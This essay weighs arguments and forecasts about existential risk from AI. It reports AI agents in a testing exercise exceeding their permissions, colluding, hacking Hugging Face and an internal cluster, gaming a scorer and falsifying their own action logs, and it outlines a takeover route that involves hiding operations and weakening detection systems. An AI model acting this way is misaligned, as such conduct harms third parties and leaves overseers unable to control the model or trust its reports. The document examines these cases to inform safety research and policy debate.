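Yudkowsky and Soares take the argument further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book, superintelligences built with current methods could have an enormous variety of final goals that researchers can barely predict or shape. The goals they pursue as means are easier to predict, just as drivers with different destinations nearly all need to stop for fuel. The danger comes from their indifference to people and doesn't require malice.

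The comparison with drivers also illustrates Thorstad's point, because drivers need fuel but buy it rather than seize a refinery. They care about other people, would probably fail if they tried, and need only a full tank. An AI might have none of these reasons for restraint if it cared nothing for people, could defeat anyone who opposed it, and had a goal that more resources would always serve. If such an AI found power useful, it would have little reason not to take it from everyone. The disagreement is mainly about whether training would produce an AI like this.

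Thorstad thinks AI is unlikely to be misaligned badly enough to disempower humanity. He accepts that some misalignment is almost inevitable, but notes that even an AI that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned. To disempower humanity, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that concern. He thinks the dramatic examples of misalignment involve simple agents with crude instructions, whereas language models learn from text on nearly every subject and understand a good deal about morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused, saying that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

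This is good evidence against the old fear that an AI would follow instructions too literally, with disastrous results, because it could not understand what people meant. It is much weaker evidence about what an AI would do. GPT-4o was answering a question about an obviously monstrous plan, not working on a long task where it might find a harmful shortcut that nobody had mentioned. An AI hiding its goals would give the same answer. A better test is how systems behave when they do not expect a moral question.

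So the proponents do not meet Thorstad's demand for an argument that a wide range of agents would likely pursue power to the point of catastrophe. They identify ways an AI could acquire a bad goal and hide it, but do not show that the goal would usually be bad enough to make the AI seek power to that point. Thorstad gives reasons to hope that training will produce decent goals, but does not show that it reliably will.

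### The burden of proof

Thorstad says that a strong claim needs "a correspondingly strong argument", and that the level of international concern about AI needs similarly strong support. That standard is right for the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which predicts that everyone will die, but too demanding for the claim that the danger is serious enough to justify precautions.

An engineer who finds a crack in a dam above a town needs strong evidence to announce that the dam will collapse, but she only has to show that a collapse is reasonably possible to ask the operator to lower the water level while she inspects it. The operator could not refuse on the grounds that most cracked dams hold.

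Anyone who warns that AI would seek power has to show evidence of a specific flaw in how AI systems are built or trained. Häggström ends his defence of the argument by saying that the risk is not zero, although he adds that he does not mean it is tiny. A nonzero risk alone would justify almost nothing, as Pascal's mugging illustrates. Reward mis-specification and goal misgeneralization come closer to the evidence needed. Researchers have seen both happen in simple systems and can explain how they could also happen in more capable ones.

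How much more evidence someone needs depends on what they propose. The theory is enough to justify testing AI systems for hidden goals, paying outsiders to look for dangerous behaviour, and asking a company to show, before it deploys a powerful system, that it can shut the system down. These measures are a small burden compared with the possible harm, and the company is in a better position than the public to produce the evidence. A ban lasting decades, or a military strike on a data centre, would do enormous harm even if the danger were imaginary. Justifying such measures requires much better evidence than the theory provides, both that the danger is real and that the measures would reduce it.

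## Observed behaviour and progress of AI systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. Until then, critics who called the danger speculative could point out that most examples of misaligned AI came from simple systems or staged experiments. This case involved capable systems and a real victim. How much it supports the argument for existential risk depends on what led the agents to do it and how much further they would have gone.

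### The July intrusion

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day in August. Three outside researchers wrote it: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which cut off their access on 13 July. Agents then gained control of one of OpenAI's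 own research clusters. OpenAI noticed this on 19 July and linked it to the attack on Hugging Face a day later.

OpenAI ran the exercises with fewer safeguards than it uses in its products, to find out what its models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. Many of the exercises also seem to have been unintentionally impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

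OpenAI identifies four patterns that contributed to the behaviour. The agents cheated to earn rewards, kept going when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. When the company reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that complex cheating had become more common as training went on and that training had reinforced it. This may have made the model more likely to use similar tricks in the exercises. If so, this is reward mis-specification in a far more capable system than the one that put a bucket over its head.

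Fortune (2026) reported early on that the agents were searching Hugging Face for answers, but METR found that they could already work out the flag for any task. After reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version did not include that check, so the agents could have scored full marks by simply submitting the flags. OpenAI's report still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver of the incident, but on either account the agents were trying to pass a test.

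METR infers what agents believed or wanted from their actions and from the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. Its figures are approximate because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and used other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions.

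### What the motive says about power-seeking

To get a better score, the agents acquired passwords, computing resources and administrator access, none of which had been their goal. Some stopped working on their own tasks and looked for anything that might be useful to the group. This is instrumental convergence in a real system, and it supports the claim that capable agents with modest goals will sometimes seek power. But the agents' assignment was to hack something, so gaining access to computers was an obvious way to do it. Their behaviour is weaker evidence of what an agent would do if asked to plan a holiday or translate a novel.

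The behaviour METR observed falls well short of what Thorstad calls catastrophic goal pursuit, in which agents pursue a goal to the point where success would permanently disempower humanity. An agent whose only goal is to pass a test has no obvious use for power once it has passed. Nothing in METR's findings suggests that the agents had power as a goal in itself or had plans for the world.

An AI system attacked a company for a trivial motive. Fortune reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. Its lack of malice is not reassuring, because the argument for existential risk never depended on malice. In Bostrom's 2002 scenario, a machine that is likewise just completing a task turns the solar system into a computer.

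METR also found from the transcripts that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent resumed as if someone with authority had approved the attack. Of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the message board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined in. A few refused, calling it clearly unethical, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

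Nobody asked these agents a moral question, so their behaviour provides a kind of test that Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o could not. Their understanding of right and wrong restrained some of them, but it protected only weakly against misconduct when the task and the other agents pushed them towards it. It might restrain them more if the harm were greater. A person who cheats on an exam and breaks into an office to find out how the examiner marks it has shown poor character, but that isn't evidence that they would kill the examiner.

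The most worrying finding is that at least 20% of the agents in METR's sample expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. However, people use the same records to find out what agents have done, and METR could not rule out having missed some better-hidden changes.

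### Other cases, and how common they are

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. According to Fortune (2026), the models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest incidents took place in April.

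The models were doing hacking exercises set in a fictional scenario. A model told this may mistake a real company's computer for part of the exercise. These cases are therefore weaker evidence of a willingness to break rules than the Hugging Face transcripts, in which agents wrote that they were attacking a real third party. The cases still show that OpenAI was not the only company whose tests harmed outsiders.

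Incidents of this sort show what can happen, but not how often. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has reported 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, or about one run in twelve. If the runs were independent, that result would be consistent with a true rate between about 4% and 15%. This is a rate of acting without permission, which covers a wide range of behaviour, and not a rate of attempted takeover.

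Rates also depend heavily on the conditions. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Running many agents can offset that improvement. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack something without those protections, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten attackers, and in July a single agent's message was enough to start the main message board.

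### From breaking rules to taking control

An AI that acts outside its instructions is misaligned in an ordinary sense. To conclude that it would disempower humanity, we would also need to know how long its goals last, how much harm it would accept, whether safeguards restrain it, and whether it could defeat people trying to stop it. The table compares what happened in July with what researchers could look for next.

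| Needed for disempowerment | What happened in July 2026 | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A goal that outlasts one task | Agents handed their work on to other agents, but only to cheat on the same set of exercises | What agents do with their access after they believe they have passed |
| Willingness to do grave harm to people | Agents knowingly attacked a company, but had no occasion to choose whether to injure anyone | Simulations in which the same reward requires more and more serious harm |
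| Misbehaviour despite safeguards | Many of the usual safeguards were off | Rates of misbehaviour across all runs with safeguards on |
| Power to defeat people who resist | Hugging Face locked the agents out, and the models stayed on OpenAI's computers | Exercises in which defenders try to regain control from an AI |

METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, whether the Hugging Face incident belonged to a wider pattern, and how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry might take weeks or months and should cover the agents' willingness to do worse, their training, and whether the developer's planned remedies address the causes. This last point matters because training an AI to stop the cheating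 people notice could leave it cheating undetected.

The agents were also unable to leave OpenAI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) describes them as having "gone rogue", but notes that they did not copy themselves elsewhere. They kept running on OpenAI's computers, and the company could turn them off once it knew what they were doing.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a separate personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The earlier cases typically involved a single agent that edited a test or found an answer file. In the July incident, hundreds of agents worked together for days, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

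In her scenario, a takeover would begin inside the AI company. Agents would set up a hidden operation on the company's computers, weaken the systems meant to detect it, and draw newer models into it. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents would gain control of how it built later models. They could seize power outright once governments and armies depended on those models.

Cotra's 50% expresses her alarm and is not a measurement, since nobody has seen an AI takeover or knows how far away one is. Her route also needs agents to care about the hidden operation for months or years, and the July agents cared about a test. But people will soon be able to check one of her claims, that the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up such an operation within six months of her writing, by early 2027. If researchers find by then that agents can do it in a realistic simulation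 but never try unless told to, her claim about ability will hold up and the rest of the route will look less likely.

### The sceptics' reading

Before the incidents, sceptics had criticised the quality of research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers at the time told striking stories of chimpanzees that seemed to use sign language. But when the psychologist Herbert Terrace and his team studied films of a chimpanzee named Nim, they found that he had mostly been copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in the work on scheming, including relying too much on anecdotes, readily describing AI systems in human terms, and lacking a clear theory of what scheming is.

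This criticism applies only partly to the July incident. Nobody designed the exercises to tempt the agents into attacking another company, and METR based its conclusions on more than a thousand transcripts rather than a few memorable ones. But the warning about human terms still applies. Cotra describes agents' help for one another as "altruism", whereas OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began when the training it gives some models to work in teams carried over to tasks where the agents should have worked alone.

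The break-in was real even if its explanation is mundane, but the explanation affects what we should expect next. Agents that helped one another out of something like loyalty might do so in many situations, whereas new training might remove a habit they had picked up from earlier training. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could compare similar agents with and without team training, the sort of controlled experiment that Summerfield and colleagues want.

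In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a broader alternative to the fear of superintelligence. They described AI as a tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, that people can and should keep under control. They did not expect this to require drastic policy interventions.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by AI as Normal Technology in September 2026, revisits the argument. It says the earlier work paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing models, was too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. But it treats the incidents mainly as a failure of control, meaning the restrictions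 and monitoring that people place around an AI, and argues that further spending on control would do more good than further spending on alignment.

OpenAI's own findings support Narayanan and Kapoor on the incident. The company had systems that monitor agents' written reasoning, but had not switched them on for these exercises. It says that its current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that control remains unsolved and will need more investment as agents improve. Cotra worries that future agents will hide from the monitors. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning works only as long as the agent writes its plans down.

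Narayanan and Kapoor also think the incidents support their continuity hypothesis, since the behaviour became obvious while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding it. If that pattern continues, people will have a chance to learn from small failures before they face large ones. The record of 2026 is mixed, because people had an early warning but failed to act on it. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what was happening, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within a week.

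Other critics object to describing AI systems as rebelling. When Scientific American asked the computer scientist Alan Woodward whether the agent had really run amok, he said no. The title of Archer and Suhendra (2026), *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, makes a similar denial, but the subtitle adds that the systems "still pose risks". Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that agents act of their own volition, though its two writers say they have no special expertise in AI and accept that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

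These are good reasons not to treat the agents as rebels or conscious beings. However, the power-seeking argument applies to any system that pursues goals in ways its makers did not intend and that people cannot stop, even if it has no consciousness or free will. The July agents pursued goals in unintended ways for several days, until people stopped them.

The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan goes further. When Mounk asked him about the incident in the interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan called existential risk from AI "made-up", a product of science fiction about as likely as a hostile alien landing. The comparison was easier to defend before 2026. Nobody has met an alien, but companies are building more capable agents every few months and have seen some break out of tests. Kaplan may still be right that extinction is very unlikely, but he would need to say which step in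 the argument fails.

People who fear AI can also overstate their case. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with a large social impact, is subtitled "we are losing control of AI agents". OpenAI lost control of its agents for some days but then regained it, and one episode does not establish a trend. An article in Lawfare adds that AI companies can benefit from frightening stories, because a model that breaks into another company also looks powerful. It uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims. The author does not suggest that OpenAI staged the breach, and the outside investigation makes the incident harder to dismiss as advertising.

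### Whether progress will explode

The speed of AI progress partly determines whether later agents could defeat the people trying to stop them. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as one that happens over minutes, hours or days. In a fast takeoff, people might have no time to learn from a failure like the one in July.

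In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that we should not assume that the intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate for a long time. He says this is a strong claim and that growth in other fields usually slows down. Good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used the easy ones. One slow part of the process can delay all the others, and physical constraints such as energy supply limit computers. Huge increases in computing power have also often brought only steady improvements in performance, for example in chess.

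One of his examples is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that each doubling eventually needed 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Believers in an intelligence explosion can reply that AI might supply the extra researchers. Unlike a chip, an AI able to do research could work on its own successor, and its owner could run thousands of copies.

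The outcome then depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes a year, and every doubling makes research twice as fast. If each new doubling requires three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27 months, so progress slows. If it requires one and a half times as much work, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If the times kept shrinking at this rate, infinitely many doublings would, on paper, fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process long before that, but a great deal could happen first.

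The chip figures support Thorstad's argument less than they appear to. An 18-fold increase in effort over about 21 doublings means each doubling required only about 15% more effort than the one before. If AI research became harder at that rate, an explosion would be possible as long as each doubling of ability made research more than about 15% faster. Thorstad's point about slow parts of the process may therefore matter more. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly but the remaining tenth took as long as before, research would be only ten times faster, however intelligent the AI became.

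In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) models one such limit, the time it takes to test an idea. A researcher picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random from a pool where a fraction r of ideas are useful. The chance of picking a useful idea is β + (1 − β)r. If one idea in 100 is useful, raising β from 0.1 to 0.9 raises this chance from about 11% to 90%, so discoveries come roughly eight times faster. If half the ideas are useful, the same increase in β makes discoveries come less than twice as fast, because even a researcher with a low β often picks a useful idea.

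In Luuk's simulations, a researcher who chose tests perfectly took 902 units of time to find everything when tests were slow, as in physical experiments, and 9.4 units when tests were 100 times faster, as in software. Intelligence avoided wasted tests but did not shorten the necessary ones, because the model assumes that a cleverer researcher cannot design a quicker test. Real researchers often do. Luuk also accepts that testing time limits progress less in purely digital fields, and much AI research is digital. The limit applies more strongly to the later steps in catastrophe scenarios, such as inventing a new weapon, than to an AI's improvement of its own software.

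### What the measurements show

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the "time horizon". Its researchers record how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimate the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. These rates imply growth of about 3.6 times and 17 times a year, respectively.

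Progress on this measure has therefore sped up, which is evidence against predictions of a slowdown by now. It is still weak evidence of an explosion. Doubling every 89 days is very fast growth, but an explosion requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. A single speed-up could also have a one-time cause, such as a new training method or a surge of spending.

METR's time-horizon measure is becoming less informative. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, equal to about a month of progress at the faster rate. In May, it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so an acceleration or slowdown beyond that point would be difficult to detect.

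A longer time horizon is also not the same as greater intelligence. Toby Ord has suggested that an AI system may have a roughly constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task. On that assumption, a system with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of failing in each hour, and one with a 16-hour horizon has about a 4% chance. The newer system's horizon is sixteen times longer because it makes far fewer mistakes, and it may have no ideas that the older one could not have had. That improvement is enormous for someone who uses AI to write software, but its meaning is less clear for Thorstad's question about general intelligence.

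An acceleration of AI research caused by AI itself would be more direct evidence. Anthropic has looked for a sustained twofold acceleration, which would fit two years of progress into one, and has not found it. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay about two case studies in which AI agents tried to answer questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a general limit, but they suggest that being able to write code quickly does not yet make AI agents good at research.

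These findings make it less likely that an explosion had already begun, but they do not rule out a later one. In the example where doublings take 12 months, then nine, then less than seven, progress does not reach twice its original pace until the fourth doubling, more than two years after the start. Someone who looked for a twofold acceleration in the second year would have missed an explosion that was already under way.

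The argument for catastrophe can also work without an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith's premises require only systems that are very good at the tasks that bring power, and one way to increase power is to run more copies. METR thinks the July agents, by pooling their work, achieved results that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. But the agents also got in one another's way, crashed some of their own runs and, by 13 July, had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

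## Forecasts and surveys of the probability of catastrophe

A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% can get the number from past frequencies, from a model or from judgement. Car insurers use frequencies, counting accidents among drivers who resemble the new customer. A model derives a probability from how something works. For example, a die has six equal faces, so a four should come up one time in six even if nobody has thrown that die. Someone who uses judgement weighs whatever they know and estimates a probability.

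In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that none of these methods estimates existential risk from AI well enough to guide governments. Estimating a probability from frequencies requires a reference class, a set of past events that resemble the future one. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these helps much in judging whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

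Astronomers can model the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests also help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it, and nobody can model these as a physical system. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming it would need about as much as a human brain. That assumption is shaky, and the estimate doesn't show whether people would lose control of AGI.

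The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, gave such an estimate in September 2026. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

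Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly political. They think a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so an official who acts on a probability must be able to explain where it came from. They do not object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts for their own decisions.

The critics are right that an estimate isn't credible just because it is expressed as a probability. But an estimate can be supported by evidence that falls short of a frequency or a full model. A doctor who sees the first cases of a new disease has neither, but if she knows how similar viruses behave, her estimate of how far it will spread is better than a guess. Breaking an estimate of AI risk into parts is one way to check whether it has any such support.

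### Multiplying Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith did this in 2021 for his six premises. The table shows his figures and how the result changes if each is ten percentage points lower or higher. The probability of the last premise can rise only to 100%.

| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility by 2070 | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| Incentives | 80% | 70% | 90% |
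| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

If each of Carlsmith's premises varies by 10 points in either direction, the highest result is nearly eight times the lowest. Yet hardly anyone could say with confidence whether alignment difficulty deserves 30%, 40% or 50%. If the premises vary by 20 points, the result ranges from 0.4% to 26%. Carlsmith rounded his product to 5%, and a year later he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Adding about eight points to every premise would have produced that change.

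The estimates vary too much for 5% to be treated as a measurement. That doesn't mean the danger is small, since even 1.6% is about one chance in 60 that humanity permanently loses power.

Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on the future of AI, argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty about each step covers several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Readers disputed how he averaged, which can greatly affect the result. If we think the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, the simple average is about 5%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1%.

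The simple average is the correct figure for someone who has to act without knowing which estimate is right. In 1,000 worlds with a 10% risk and 1,000 with a 0.1% risk, we should expect 101 catastrophes, a rate of about 5%. The geometric mean may still be a sensible way to combine several people's opinions. Bates's approach is also useful because, if most of the danger comes from a minority of possible worlds, finding out whether we live in one of them is very valuable.

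A sceptic can make almost any prediction look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps that each have an 80% probability have a combined probability of only 11%. But some extra steps are legitimate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction, because people live in many places and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. An AI that wrecked the world's institutions would still need a way to kill the survivors. Carlsmith's argument omits this step because his conclusion requires only permanent disempowerment, so his 5% is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

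The usual reply is that disaster could come by many routes. An AI might gain power by hacking, by persuasion or by threatening people with a pathogen, and stopping one route would not stop the others. If five routes each had a 5% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 23%. But all of them require a capable AI that people fail to control, so the chance of disaster by any of these routes cannot be higher than the chance of that failure. Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment already covers all of these routes.

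People who expect disaster can reverse the sceptic's method by listing everything that has to go right. Survival might require developers to solve alignment, every company to adopt the solution, and governments to keep the technology from people who would misuse it. If survival required ten such successes, each with a probability of 80%, the chance of catastrophe would be 89%. A list of steps is informative only if someone shows that each step is necessary.

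Multiplying also goes wrong if people forget that each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. Suppose AI systems have already sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage. We would then have learned that they are harder to control than we had hoped, which raises the probability of disempowerment, but we would also have been warned, which lowers it. Carlsmith's 40% has to account for both effects.

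### What AI researchers say

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues. They received 2,778 responses in October 2023, a response rate of 15%. They asked each respondent who reached the section on extinction one of three questions, all concerning "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

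| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The median for extinction from losing control of AI is also twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves. People apparently gave the more specific question a higher number because it brought a vivid danger to mind.

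The survey's questions about timing produced larger discrepancies. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. An occupation is arguably a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues also mention a related study led by Ezra Karger, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the question included examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are used to numbers, so their estimates may vary less, but if wording can change estimates this much, they are a poor guide to the risk.

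AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, repeated it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 replies. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 10%, double the 2023 median, and the mean was 18.3%.

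The doubling of the median overstates the change in the answers. Many people choose a round number, either 5% or 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half give at least 10%. That share was between 41% and 51% in the earlier survey, depending on the version, and 51% across the three versions in the later one. The mean rose by only two points. The researchers answered well over a year before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the figures do not include any reaction to it.

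About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not reply. If researchers who put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as the others, a sample in which they made up 51% would come from a population in which they made up only about 34%. In 2023, Grace and colleagues tried to limit this problem by describing the survey vaguely in their invitations and offering a $50 reward. They also looked for signs of bias among respondents and found none that would change the results much. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* on the survey that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods.

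Selection also affects surveys before any invitations go out. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and that those who think a technology is immensely powerful will readily believe it could be immensely harmful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Such optimism could raise or lower their estimates of the danger, depending on whether they also expect people to stay in control. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it sampled.

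Those employees sometimes give higher figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. The non-profit Palisade Research interviewed current and former employees of three AI companies. Among them, Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more, which he thought absurdly high. The interviewees may know things that outsiders do not, but SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative of AI company employees.

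*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows the effect of selection most clearly. People attending a Harvard event on the subject answered almost the same question as the AI researchers, and their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%. The small difference in the question and two more years of AI progress may have contributed to the high estimate, but the main reason is probably that worried people go to such events.

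Agreement among forecasts can also mislead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a median estimate of 10%, with a much narrower spread than human experts' estimates. Because these models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which includes a great deal about AI risk, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent forecasters would be.

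Headlines about catastrophe may also refer to something much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 study in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. A million deaths is about one in 8,000 people worldwide.

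### When forecasters try to persuade each other

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to try to get more careful answers than people give in surveys. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars, and the others were experts on AI or other dangers. They spent months making forecasts and trying to change one another's minds.

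Narayanan and Kapoor report results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

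The institute followed this with a smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which paired 11 experts who were worried about AI with 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. This time participants estimated the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, a broader category than extinction. The worried group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, and neither group moved much towards the other.

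The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to reduce the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The July 2026 incident did not settle this question, because OpenAI's agents never copied themselves elsewhere.

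The two groups' starting probabilities help explain why evidence moved people so little. Suppose both groups see something that is ten times more likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it isn't. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, the worried group should go from 20% to 71%, but the sceptics only from 0.12% to 1.2%. To bring the sceptics up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times more likely if catastrophe were coming. A few weeks of conversation rarely produces evidence that strong, and the two groups would probably also disagree about how strong it was.

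The two groups' forecasts were closer for the distant future. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, the worried group's median forecast was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon AI could do such harm and how bad it would be, rather than whether AI is dangerous at all.

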